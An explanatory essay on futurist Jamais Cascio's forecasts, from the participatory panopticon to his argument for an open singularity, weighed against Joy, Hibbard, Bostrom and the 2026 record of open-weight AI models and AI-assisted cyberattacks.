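# Jamais Cascio on open technology, the singularity and the future of AI

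## Who is Jamais Cascio, and how did his first well-known forecast turn out?

Jamais Cascio is an American futurist who makes his living describing possible futures for companies, governments and non-profit groups. He has long argued that powerful technologies, including artificial intelligence, are safer when many people can inspect and shape them. He studied history, anthropology and political science, and in the 1990s, according to Danaylov (2012), in *Jamais Cascio on the Singularity*, he was technology specialist at Global Business Network, a consultancy that pioneered planning with imagined futures. In 2003 he co-founded WorldChanging, a website about tools and ideas for a "bright green" future, and he wrote more of it than any other contributor. He started his own blog, Open the Future, in March 2006. The Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in Palo Alto, California,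 made him a Distinguished Fellow in 2010. He is also a Senior Fellow at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. His IEET biography also lists more unusual work, including science-fiction game settings and a 2007 estimate of a cheeseburger's carbon footprint, which ran in dozens of newspapers.

His first book, *Hacking the Earth* (2009), is about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming. He wrote *Navigating the Age of Chaos* (2025) with Bob Johansen and Angela F. Williams. It is about BANI (Brittle, Anxious, Nonlinear, Incomprehensible), his framework for describing how people experience a chaotic world.

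Danaylov had meant to interview Cascio about war, climate and ethics, but they spent most of the time on the singularity. This is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict or steer. The proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which quickly design even better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good described that loop in 1965. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made "singularity" the usual name for the result in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that it would happen in 2045.

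### Scenarios and the four-box method

Most of Cascio's professional work consists of scenarios. A scenario describes one possible future in order to test plans and assumptions. In *What If?*, Global Business Network's guide for non-profit groups, Scearce and Fulton (2004) define scenarios as "provocative and plausible stories" and say that they are not predictions. Planners therefore write them in sets, usually of three or four. The practice grew out of American military planning after the Second World War. Herman Kahn took it to corporations in the 1960s, and Pierre Wack developed it at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s.

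The guide's main example is from South Africa in 1991, when politicians, activists, unionists and business leaders wrote four stories about the end of apartheid. In one, negotiations broke down; in another, a long transition left the government too weak to satisfy anyone; and in a third, a new government's heavy public spending crashed the economy. In the fourth, all sides made slow progress together. Scearce and Fulton say the stories gave the public debate a common language, though they were writing for the firm that sold the method.

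The quickest way to produce such a set is the four-box method. Planners pick two important but uncertain forces and draw them as the axes of a grid. According to *2x2 Scenarios*, a how-to page from the United Nations Development Programme, they should give each axis two specific, opposite ends and write one story for each of the four corners. Cascio used this method in a November 2023 essay on how AI might have changed life by 2040, written for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. His two uncertainties were whether people can see and choose the part AI plays in their lives, and whether AI can recognise and refuse an illegal or unethical order.

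| | AI can refuse illegal or unethical orders | AI carries out whatever it is told |
|---|---|---|
| People can see and choose AI's role | Careful Choices | AI as Infrastructure |
| People cannot see or choose AI's role | Angel on the King's Shoulder | And Then It Got Worse |

Cascio thought the first box was the healthiest and the last "depressingly close" to the 2020s. The third shows the method's value, because the grid required him to describe a future that few people extrapolating from 2023 would have imagined. In it, a benevolent dictatorship keeps AI systems as ethical monitors, perhaps while rationing its way through a climate emergency. The grid also illustrates the usual complaint about the method, which is that it builds four futures from two forces and gives little attention to anything else. Here the neglected factor is how capable the machines become. Cascio mentions human-level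 AI in each box, but only as something that may or may not exist.

At least three of any four mutually exclusive scenarios will not happen, so a scenario writer's work has to be useful even when it is wrong. This is roughly what Cascio means by his favourite phrase, "usefully wrong". In *BANI and the Participatory Panopticon*, Cascio (2023) explains it as drawing insights and connections from forecasts that missed. In another look back, quoted in Velcro City's *Past futures / participatory panopticon revisited*, he compares foresight to a vaccination, because people who have already imagined a disruption are readier for it, whether or not it comes. The profession also expects him to keep his wishes out of his forecasts. In a discussion on the online forum the WELL, he told Legrand, Poskanzer and colleagues (2013) that this is fairly easy with mobile phones but very hard with climate or poverty,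 where he wants to talk about what should happen.

*The Future Is A Fraud*, a March 2015 post on the blog Amor Mundi, attacks the idea of being "usefully wrong." It argues that every discipline learns from its mistakes, but a discipline's value comes from trying to get things right, and nobody would listen to a science that advertised its models as wrong in interesting ways. The post also questions why anyone would study the errors of futurists when they could study those of actual scientists and scholars.

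This has some merit. If forecasters get credit for foresight when they are right and call their misses lessons, no outcome can count against them. They can avoid this by writing down detailed forecasts with dates and checking them later. io9's *What is “forensic futurism”?* relays a similar request from Cascio, that futurists examine why serious forecasts fail. His best-known early forecast is specific enough to check this way.

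### The participatory panopticon

Cascio began writing about the participatory panopticon in 2003 and speaking about it in 2005. The name comes from the Panopticon, a prison for which the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham campaigned from 1785. A jailer in its central tower could watch any prisoner without being seen. According to Scientific American, the tower could often stand empty, because prisoners who could not tell whether anyone was looking would guard themselves out of fear.

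Cascio's version replaces the tower with ordinary people who record whatever happens around them, keep it, and show it to the world at once. He expected three things that were getting better and cheaper to make this possible together: always-on network connections, portable cameras, and data storage. This was a stretch at the time, when camera phones took terrible pictures and uploading even a small one could take minutes.

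People would adopt each piece voluntarily, for sensible reasons such as protecting themselves or remembering what a friend had said, and together those choices would produce constant observation. Treder (2009), in *Participatory Panopticon's Bumpy Road*, reproduces Cascio's description of a "bottom-up version of the constantly watched society". Governments and corporations would keep watching too, but Cascio expected "millions of Little Brothers and Little Sisters" to swamp them.

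Cascio's early versions of the forecast went well beyond phones. IEET's *Jamais on ITConversations* (2005) summarises the keynote that introduced the idea, in which camera phones evolve into "Personal Memory Assistants" and every activity is recorded. In a May 2006 interview, whose transcript Elon University published, he said to expect "something like a Tivo for our life", a reference to the television recorder, with devices available within about ten years. The Institute for the Future's *Politics* (2007) added that privacy was already gone and that secrecy might disappear too.

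This attracted Cascio because it gave people a chance to watch the powerful. In a November 2006 talk, he called this sousveillance, or "watching from below", as opposed to surveillance, watching from above. His example was the 2004 Republican convention in New York, where police and citizen groups both filmed the arrests of protesters. Citing the *New York Times*, he said the citizens' tapes proved that police had edited many of their own tapes to make protesters look guilty, and that courts threw out up to 90% of the arrests.

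He drew here on David Brin, the science-fiction writer whose book *The Transparent Society* (1998) makes the general case. In Cosmic Log's *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother* (2025), Brin says people today have more freedom and privacy than their ancestors because they "can look back and hold the mighty accountable". He calls this reciprocal accountability. Brin argues for running society this way, while Cascio was forecasting what would happen whether or not anyone argued for it. In a December 2006 column for the website Futurismic, Cascio called the panopticon a "haphazard form of reciprocal accountability, relying more on scandal than on process", and asked for rules to make it more responsible.

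### How the forecast turned out

Cascio assessed his own forecast in January 2023, so the assessment may be generous, but he did record misses. He had put too much weight on always-on recording, because he underestimated how intrusive it would feel, and on wearable devices, which he judged still a few years off. He thinks he was right about the central prediction, that masses of people would document the world in real time through personal devices, with large effects on politics. His main example is police abuse, which he says persisted for decades because each scandal looked like an exception, a view that phone cameras made very hard to defend.

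Cascio's timing was less accurate. In March 2009, Treder still gave Cascio's estimate as "probably within the next decade, certainly within the next two". That was comfortably right for phones, but the first decade passed without full life archives coming into common use. Camera glasses have found a mass market since Cascio wrote his retrospective, so part of the forecast came true near the end of the second decade, but their owners mostly film short clips on command rather than record whole days.

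The Futurismic column may be the best early text to test him on, because it makes smaller claims. He expected several people to film the same event from different angles, which would answer the standard defence that a clip leaves out what came before. He also expected police officers to start wearing cameras for their own protection. Both things happened. But he had also written that body cameras would deter misconduct more if the public could see the recordings soon afterwards. In his retrospective, he says that officers can switch the cameras off, that the cameras tend to "fail" at the critical moment, and that many departments treat the footage as private. He adds that attempts to change the law on police accountability have mostly failed, though public ideas about the legitimate use of force have changed a lot.

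So the forecast was accurate about exposure and much less accurate about consequences. In an early example from February 2009, police in East Haven arrested James Manship, a Catholic priest who filmed how officers treated minorities. The officers wrote in their report that he had been holding an "unknown shiny silver object". Treder describes Manship's fifteen-second video, in which an officer asks about the camera, the priest says he is filming, and the officer comes towards him before the picture goes blank. The video contradicted the report but did not prevent the arrest.

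### Little Brothers and each other

The first reader to comment on the 2006 column wondered whether citizens might use these technologies to take part in their own oppression. The reader wrote that Cascio seemed to assume people would always turn their cameras on the powerful. This was a little unfair, since Cascio had warned in the column that the panopticon "watches us all" and mentioned the "dog poop girl", a South Korean woman who became notorious through photographs posted online. Still, he spent only a paragraph on that danger and most of the column on the benefits.

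Bernard Harcourt later argued in his book *Exposed* that both Orwell and the prison model overlook pleasure, The Intercept's *Why Do We Expose Ourselves* (2016) reports. He says the panopticon has become participatory, but that it resembles an amusement park or a shopping mall, where people give themselves away willingly and powerful interests profit. Cascio was reassured that people would choose to carry the tools that made them transparent, whereas Harcourt thinks this willingness is how the control works.

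By 2023 Cascio had conceded most of this. He wrote that making permanent surveillance participatory does not make it less oppressive. He described people who alter their faces in photographs because they know strangers may judge them for their looks or for something they did years ago. He also described swarm attacks, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of people turn on someone they have heard did something wrong. They send threats, publish private details and make hoax calls that send armed police to the victim's door. Sometimes the crowd targets the wrong person because of a shared name or someone's malice. He no longer knew what could limit the harm, because each component is useful on its own and the public's ability to watch the powerful had become, in his word, "critical". In the retrospective that Velcro City quotes, he wrote more bluntly that the panopticon "was never going to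 change who we are", only make it harder to hide.

AI affects the remaining claim, that more cameras bring more accountability, in two ways. The first is fakery, which Cascio foresaw. In his 2006 column he predicted faked phone videos of candidates before the 2008 election and noted that a scandal usually travels further than its correction. His remedy was to have many people filming, since a fake is hard to sustain when a dozen others recorded the same scene. Since 2025 anyone has been able to generate realistic video with sound from a typed description. Cascio's remedy probably still works for a protest on a crowded street, but it does little for an event with one witness, where a true recording is now easier to dismiss as a fake. This matters now in the United States, where, Brin told Cosmic Log in August 2025, people follow the vans of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and put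 out calls on social media. That is sousveillance much as Cascio imagined it, and it depends on viewers believing what they see.

The other way is search, which the early texts help less to explain. An archive that nobody has time to watch threatens very few people, but software that can search all of it removes that protection. (Roughly) Daily's *He is seen, but he does not see* quotes the journalists Jason Koebler and Joseph Cox of 404 Media on Ring, the doorbell-camera company, which is adding AI that turns whole neighbourhoods into "networked, automated surveillance systems", and on the separate camera network run by the company Flock. Treder's optimism in 2009 depended on recording, storage and access staying with individuals, without government or corporations monopolising them. Ring's customers bought their cameras one household at a time, for ordinary reasons like parcels and burglars,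 which is how Cascio said surveillance would spread. But the company runs the system that connects the cameras, so filming the street does not give a household the power to watch whoever searches the footage.

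## Would dangerous technology be safer if it were developed in the open?

Cascio developed his case for open technology in response to Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) could make humans "an endangered species". He said his alarm began with a chance meeting with Ray Kurzweil in 1998. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large industrial effort, but Joy thought the new technologies would mostly require knowledge, and that their products might copy themselves. In an interview with Casey Walker, he said a nation, a company, a group or one person could cause a disaster, and that it might start as an accident.

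Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up or tightly restricting technologies judged too dangerous, along with some lines of research. Kurzweil and the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, whose letters *Technology Review* printed as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, both rejected the idea. Kurzweil did share Joy's fear of technologies that copy themselves.

Cascio debated Joy in April 2000, the month the essay appeared. By Cascio's account, Joy wanted a top-down international regime to control AI and nanotechnology, which he compared to nuclear weapons. Cascio answered that openness would protect people better. *Open the Future* (Cascio, 2004) sets out the full argument, and Cascio later gave his blog the same name.

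Others had reached the same answer. *Article critiquing Bill Joy*, which circulated on a mailing list, borrows the phrase "the weapon of openness" from an essay that Arthur Kantrowitz, a professor at Dartmouth College, had written more than ten years earlier. It cites as a warning an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets, after which German missiles hit London rather than British missiles hitting Germany. This is a better argument against restricting one's own side than for openness, because Germany developed those missiles in a secret military programme.

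### The 2004 essay

Cascio argued that government bans on a technology push the work into secretive agencies, political movements and corporations that rarely act for the public. His examples are the US National Security Agency, the agribusiness company Monsanto and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He expected treaties to fail too, because he thought competition between states was the main force pushing towards a singularity, and that no state would let an opponent get ahead in intelligent machines, whatever it had signed. He called the fear of falling behind a "singularity gap", after the "missile gap" that alarmed Americans early in the nuclear arms race, and expected it to be far worse.

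Cascio may expect too much of a treaty. He cites hidden nuclear programmes as evidence that restriction fails, but in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. A restriction can be worth having even if some evade it, though ideas are harder to restrict than uranium.

The rest of Cascio's essay depends on the claim that if the dangerous uses of a technology require knowledge, so do the defences against them, and that knowledge grows faster when more people have it. He compared the coming technologies to computer viruses. General ignorance about software does not stop viruses, he wrote, but leaves a knowledgeable few free to do damage and lets companies deny that their products have flaws. Publishing the code might help "a few minor sociopaths", but it also lets a much larger group find and repair the flaws.

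His evidence was open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. He wrote that its many developers did a "demonstrably better job" of resisting attack than a company's own programmers, though he gave no figures. Experience since then has been mixed. The Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read passwords and keys from web servers, was in openly published encryption code that few people had examined, and nobody reported it for about two years, until 2014.

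Cascio also favored openness for a political reason. He argued that companies find it harder to build monopolies, hide a technology's implications or exaggerate what it can do when anyone can read the plans. He thought the 20th century had shown that openness, by which he meant democracy, free expression and transparency, was the surest way to rein in power.

Cascio's example is germ detection. In early 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would upgrade its air-quality monitors to detect some of the germs a terrorist might release. Analysing the samples took so much computing that it limited the number of monitors and the range of germs they could detect. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers, modelled on Folding@Home, in which volunteers lent their machines to study how proteins fold. The network would confirm a threat quickly. Any biologist with time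 and equipment could then download the data and start on a treatment, while government laboratories carried on as before.

The plan is sensible, but it supports Cascio's argument less than he wanted. It makes the monitoring data public, which mainly helps defenders, and publishes nothing about how to make the germ, so Joy could have accepted all of it.

The practical proposals are also milder than the theory. Cascio presented them as first steps towards a fully open system that he expected to take a long time:

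- Lift the limits that governments put on academic discussion and publication after the attacks of September 2001.
- Use open-source software in public institutions, above all in voting machines.
- Put publicly funded research in the public domain.
- Cut back copyright and patent rules that pay companies long after the inventor has died.
- Persuade the people developing powerful technologies to open their research, which he called "the critical step".

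### The 2007 talk

On 8 September 2007, Cascio made a somewhat different argument to a different audience at the second Singularity Summit in San Francisco. About 600 people attended, according to Bailey (2007) in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence hosted the summit, and its main goal was to make sure any smarter-than-human machine would be friendly to people.

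Cascio began with video games and camera phones. He, John Smart and Jerry Paffendorf had just written the Metaverse Roadmap, a set of scenarios for the next decade of immersive, networked technology. They used the four-box method, with one axis running from tools that add to a person's abilities to simulations of whole worlds, and the other from technology about the self to technology about the surroundings.

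- **Virtual Worlds:** people work and play as digital characters in places like Second Life.
- **Mirror Worlds:** institutions use detailed models of the real world, like Google Earth with live sensors, to follow economies and the environment.
- **Augmented Reality:** devices add information to what a person sees, such as the name and reputation of someone waving from down the street.
- **Lifelogging:** devices record a person's life as a second memory, as in the participatory panopticon.

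Cascio said that intelligent software would improve all four and that any of them could eventually lead to self-aware machines that modify themselves. All four could also become dystopias if some people had far more control over information than others.

He then argued that software is "inherently political" because it carries the choices and biases of the people who make it. Some are obvious, as when a music player enforces copyright. Others are subtle, as in an augmented-reality filter he imagined that made sponsors easier to notice than their competitors. He thought this was true even of programs that no human writes. An evolutionary algorithm may produce code that nobody can understand, but people still choose its goal and decide which results survive. This describes modern AI training fairly well, since an automatic process sets billions of numbers, but developers choose the data and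 what counts as a good answer.

Cascio did not expect people to trust computers blindly, because everyone has encountered software bugs. He worried that people would know a machine was biased but be unable to see how. The makers of a self-aware system might promise that it had everyone's best interests in mind but mean something quite different by the phrase. He said trust therefore depends on transparency, which requires openness. He called the result an open singularity, in which people would develop transformative technology transparently and with wide public participation.

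At minimum, Cascio wanted many more people to join decisions about the technology, and to join early, because he thought it "profoundly unethical" to transform the world without consulting those who live in it. He told the audience that talk of friendly AI would be meaningless if only the few hundred people in the room decided what it meant. He admitted that he did not know how to arrange this wider participation. He preferred to go further and make the software itself open source, so that millions of people could examine it and help write it. IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007) mentions only the open-source proposal.

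In the 2004 essay, Cascio argues for openness mainly on security grounds. When more people understand a dangerous technology, more people can stop its misuse. He repeats this argument near the end of the 2007 talk, as published by IEET, and adds the international response to the SARS epidemic as an example. But most of the talk concerns legitimacy and hidden bias, which can still be reasons for openness if the security argument fails. For example, a voter can demand to know what a machine's makers told it to value without believing that publishing its code will stop terrorists.

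Like Cascio, J. Storrs Hall, a researcher at the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, asked for openness at the Summit. Bailey reports that Hall said robots should be open source for much the same reason that outsiders audit a corporation's books. James Hughes, Cascio's colleague and the executive director of IEET, suggested that perhaps only governments should own AIs if they proved as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

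### Bostrom and Hibbard

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave the legitimacy argument a firmer basis in *Open Source AI*, a short workshop paper from about 2008. He wrote that the designers of a superhuman AI act for all of humanity whether they like it or not, much as elected officials act for voters. Anyone in that position may be tempted to serve themselves, and the usual safeguard is to make their decisions public. Hibbard also rejected Joy's comparison with nuclear weapons. He argued that an elite holding nuclear secrets has good reason not to use the bombs, because it would destroy its own economy and lose its legitimacy, whereas an elite that used AI selfishly would lose nothing and become more powerful.

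Hibbard accepted that malicious people might use an open design, but argued that benign developers should outcompete them and use good AIs to stop bad ones. He expected democracies to win because they have far more resources and because progress would be slow enough for politics to keep up. His scheme therefore relies on resources and time for safety, while an open design gives everyone else the same starting point. His evidence that openness brings out the best in people was his experience running open-source graphics projects, which he called anecdotal.

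In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was much more doubtful about the race. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them get close to finishing at the same time. He imagined an AI that needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead could do that work and still finish first, but one with a week's lead would lose to a less careful rival. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

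Cascio and Bostrom disagree most sharply about whether it is dangerous for one developer to be ahead. Cascio feared that someone with a secret lead might use it to dominate everyone else, while Bostrom thought a lead could give a careful developer time to finish the safety work. Whether a lead makes the technology safer depends on who is ahead and what they would do with the time. Cascio's singularity gap gives a reason for pessimism, since a state that fears its rivals may never feel far enough ahead to slow down. Bostrom did agree that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, which was one of the reasons OpenAI's founders gave for starting the company.

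He also doubted that defence keeps up with attack. In his example, engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. Someone will eventually release it by accident, in war or as blackmail, and the chance of avoiding this falls as more people get the technology. He did not share Hibbard's hope that many AIs would keep one another in check, because developers who share code may produce near-copies that have the same flaw and could all fail in the same way.

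Cascio answered such worries in both 2004 and 2007 by arguing that attackers get dangerous technology anyway, so secrecy mainly handicaps the defenders. This argument works less well if secrecy can delay attackers and keep their numbers down, even though it can't stop them all, because the danger in Bostrom's example depends on how many attackers there are. Defenders also need more than knowledge. Biologists who understand a new germ still have to develop a vaccine, test it and get it to people.

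Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals was probably good, and he favoured letting outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This is close to the minimum Cascio asked for, but they disagree about publishing the technology itself.

### Open-weight models in 2026

This debate now concerns real products, such as open-weight AI models. Anyone can download and run such a model's trained parameters, or weights, whether or not its developer publishes the code and training data. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail closed ones by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

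The true gap may be wider. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret, which suggests that public scores overstate how well open models perform. Either way, closed developers are months ahead of open ones, which is about as long as the safety work in Bostrom's hypothetical would take.

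This record gives some support to Cascio's claim that attackers get the technology anyway. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) worked with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party to investigate Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen write that in September an American developer found that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model "deemed too dangerous for general release" five months earlier. They also say Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from closed American models and copy their abilities. So keeping the weights secret did not stop others from copying what the models could do. But Zhipu then published its model's weights, and anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars of computing. Many attackers have this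 ability because Zhipu published it, and it is hard to say how many would have obtained it otherwise.

Attackers are using open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that private security companies are tracking the same trend. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency says the attacks are cheap largely because attackers combine free hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell illicit access to AI models, so closed models play a part too. The agency adds that the attacks exploit old weaknesses and are easy to detect for now, and that good ordinary security would stop nearly all of them.

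There is less evidence that open models help defenders. The attackers' software was designed for testing an organisation's own security, so defenders have the same tools. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months, while attacks had not yet risen to match. That is encouraging, but it concerns AI in general, not open models specifically, and attacks rose soon afterwards.

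Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, has an explanation for the imbalance that Cascio's argument leaves out. An attacking program gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, and it loses little if it fails. A defending program often gets no clear feedback, and it acts on systems that people are using, so a bad repair can cause the shutdown it was supposed to prevent. A human therefore has to approve each step, so the attacker can move faster even though both sides may have the same model and knowledge.

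A test with the Firefox web browser shows a limit of Cascio's favourite example, open-source software. Firefox's developers publish security repairs before the updated browser reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Inspectors had found the flaws, but publishing the repairs also revealed the flaws to attackers, and users were exposed until the update arrived. Cascio's volunteers can find flaws faster, but somebody still has to install the repairs. Skilled people may also be scarce. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some firms lack the capacity for the extra work, though others disagree that there is a shortage.

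Downloadable weights also differ from the open source code Cascio had in mind. A programmer can read code, find the faulty line and fix it, but weights are billions of numbers, and reading them does not show what a model will do. Outsiders can run the model, test it, retrain it and study its internal activity, which is an advantage over a closed service, but the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how these models behave. A developer also cannot take back a model that turns out to be dangerous. People rename it, adapt it and build it into other products, and a corrected version does not replace the copies already in use.

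The monopoly argument is stronger. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its K3 model in July. Releasing the weights would let other organisations run K3. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, which competes with open models, called a world dominated by them "a dystopian hellscape". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American companies using Chinese models, which businesses choose because they are cheap, capable and easy to customise. Even the chairmen, who want to keep these models out of federal contract work, call for an American open-weight programme to compete with them. The organisations that gain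 independence are mostly those that can pay for the computers, as Bostrom expected when he wrote that computing power would matter more once everyone had the algorithms.

The chairmen's view of hidden bias is surprisingly close to the one in Cascio's 2007 talk. They write that a company that adopts a model also brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". Publishing the weights does not reveal those choices, because most of them lie in the training data and in the developer's decisions about which answers to reward. Publication lets users retrain a model they dislike, but gives them no say in how the original developer trains the next one. A closed company that published its goals and let outsiders supervise its plans would come nearer to Cascio's minimum demand than an open-weight developer that kept its goals and plans secret.

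## Why does Cascio object to singularity thinking, and what did he expect instead?

Cascio objects to a belief he found among both enthusiasts and opponents of the singularity, that people have no control over the outcome. He does not say that a singularity is impossible, and in his 2004 essay he wrote that people who see the possibility of abundance are right, as are people who fear extinction. He complained that some enthusiasts talk as if the universe were built to produce a singularity, so that anyone who tries to divert it is turning down "Heaven". Many opponents want the technology controlled or eliminated, but in his view they too see people as mere victims of change.

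This is a fair description of Kurzweil. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his "law of accelerating returns" as an exponential trend that supposedly proves the singularity is inevitable and near. It is less fair to the opponents. Joy's relinquishment only makes sense if people can choose, and the Singularity Institute's hope of making superhuman machines friendly is hardly fatalistic either. Cascio's better complaint about both is that they would leave the choice to a small group, which is why he called for an open singularity.

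Cascio also described the singularity as inevitable. "Technology doesn't make the singularity inevitable; the need for power does," he wrote, referring mainly to rivalry between states. An arms race is made up entirely of human decisions, but no single participant can easily stop it. So the choice Cascio defends is mostly about how a singularity happens and whom it benefits, and he says much less about whether people could decide against one.

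The 2004 essay also describes the approach to a singularity as messier than the smooth curves suggest. Tools change faster than culture, so a society has to start adapting to the next change before it has finished adapting to the last one. People living in modern ways share streets with people hanging on to traditions, and both groups face new inventions.

In the 2012 interview, Danaylov lists "assumed machine perfection" and the lack of human agency among the things that upset Cascio most about the singularity. Cascio also criticised inventors for rarely considering the ethics and politics of what they make, and he defended irrationality and biology. "If I can't dance, I don't want to be a part of the singularity," he said, adapting a slogan attributed to the anarchist Emma Goldman, whom a comrade had scolded for dancing. The line is a joke, but its serious point seems to be that a future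 planned around intelligence may have no room for things people enjoy because they have bodies.

In *Your Posthumanism Is Boring Me*, an essay for the website io9, Cascio explains why he doubts perfection. He recalls the 1978 birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in-vitro fertilisation. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had predicted that "all hell will break loose". Instead the procedure proved troublesome, frustrating and clumsy, and then became ordinary. Cascio expects altered genomes and implants to follow the same course. He argues that people have always extended their abilities, with thrown weapons, fire and writing, and that each extension stops looking inhuman once people use it daily.

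The comparison with fertility treatment works well for things that people adopt one at a time, but less well for an intelligence explosion, because fertility treatment does not design better versions of itself. Even a flawed machine could start a cycle of improvement if it were good enough to help build a slightly less flawed one.

### "Get Smarter"

Cascio set out his fullest alternative to the singularity in *Get Smarter* (Cascio, 2009), an essay in the July/August issue of *The Atlantic*. He was responding to Nicholas Carr, who had asked in the same magazine a year earlier whether Google was making people stupid. Carr feared that the internet was destroying the "quiet spaces" in which readers form their own ideas (quoted by the Pew Research Center). Cascio replied that the tools for managing so much information were still at an early stage, and that Google was "the beginning of a solution".

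Cascio began with the eruption, about 74,000 years ago, of a volcano at what is now Lake Toba in Sumatra, which threw out some 800 cubic kilometres of ash. Some scientists, he reported, thought the cold that followed might have reduced humanity to a few thousand families. He treated the eruption as one episode in two million years of violent climate swings. According to the neurophysiologist William Calvin, people survived these swings by getting smarter, as the skill of hitting a moving animal with a rock developed into a capacity for planning. Cascio thought climate change, pandemics and the end of fossil fuels could prompt another gain in intelligence, and that this time people could produce it themselves.

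Archaeologists have since cast doubt on the near-extinction. At Pinnacle Point in South Africa, Smith and colleagues (2018) found microscopic glass from Toba in layers showing that people lived there before, during and after the eruption, and used the site more heavily afterwards. In Ethiopia, Kappelman and colleagues (2024) found that people coped with drier conditions around the time of the eruption by eating more fish, probably from shrinking pools. These findings support half of Cascio's lesson, that people adapted, but they did so with the brains they already had. Calvin's wider theory also doesn't explain why plenty of other species went through the same upheavals and stayed as they were, as a reader pointed out in *Evolution and intellect* (2009), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter.

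Cascio most wanted to strengthen fluid intelligence, which he defined as the ability to find meaning in confusion and solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge. He borrowed the writer Steven Johnson's idea that complicated television and video games exercise it. In an April 2007 blog post, quoted in *Whenever I Read a Jamais Cascio Essay, I Kinda Have to Grip* (2007), he said that fluid intelligence seemed to be rising but that the process would have limits.

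The evidence up to then supported him. The New Atlantis reported from the 2009 Singularity Summit that the economist William Dickens found individual ability hard to raise permanently, because children's gains from adoption or intensive schooling fade by adulthood. Yet whole populations had improved over decades, most of all in fluid reasoning. In Norway, however, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found that men born after the mid-1970s scored progressively worse on the army's intelligence test. Younger brothers did worse than older ones, which suggests an environmental cause. They do not attribute the decline to the internet or television, but a decline in such a well-connected country does not fit Johnson's theory well.

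Cascio expected brain implants to become obsolete too quickly to catch on. He asked who would want a 2025 brain when rivals had the 2026 model. He expected the gains to come instead from "stuff you already own". His clearest example was travel-booking software, which let anyone arrange in a few clicks a trip that had once taken an agent days. He thought ordinary people with cheap tools would likewise take over all kinds of pattern-finding jobs from experts. One MetaFilter reader objected that expert tools do not make their users experts, citing the people who had persuaded one another that vaccines cause autism.

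Cascio also imagined software that would learn which messages a person cared about and let the rest fade. In 2009, Twitter users had to sort through messages about sneezing kittens to find news of a wildfire. He expected later versions of the software to let people test decisions about where to live or what to study, learn their habits through the phone's camera and microphone, and make useful suggestions unprompted.

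The technology arrived much as Cascio described it, but social media companies mostly used it to hold people's attention. Milli and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the ranking amplified angry, divisive posts, and that users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. Cascio had raised the danger of biased filters in his 2007 talk, but in 2009 he hardly asked who would own them. A MetaFilter reader did ask, and expected "untrustworthy parties" to go on producing and filtering the information, which would benefit governments, corporations and people who already knew their way around.

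### Brain drugs and the Nöocene

The drug in the essay is modafinil, which American regulators had approved only for a few sleep disorders. Cascio had a prescription for jet lag and noticed that a standard tablet kept him awake and also made him think more clearly. He cited a 2003 University of Cambridge study that found improvements in pattern recognition and spatial planning.

Bowman and colleagues (2023) found less favorable results when they tested modafinil, two other stimulants and a placebo on 40 healthy volunteers. The volunteers had to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, they spent longer and tried more combinations, but chose worse ones. In 2009, a MetaFilter reader had criticized the whole essay on similar grounds, saying that Cascio treated the speed of thought as if it mattered more than the thoughts themselves.

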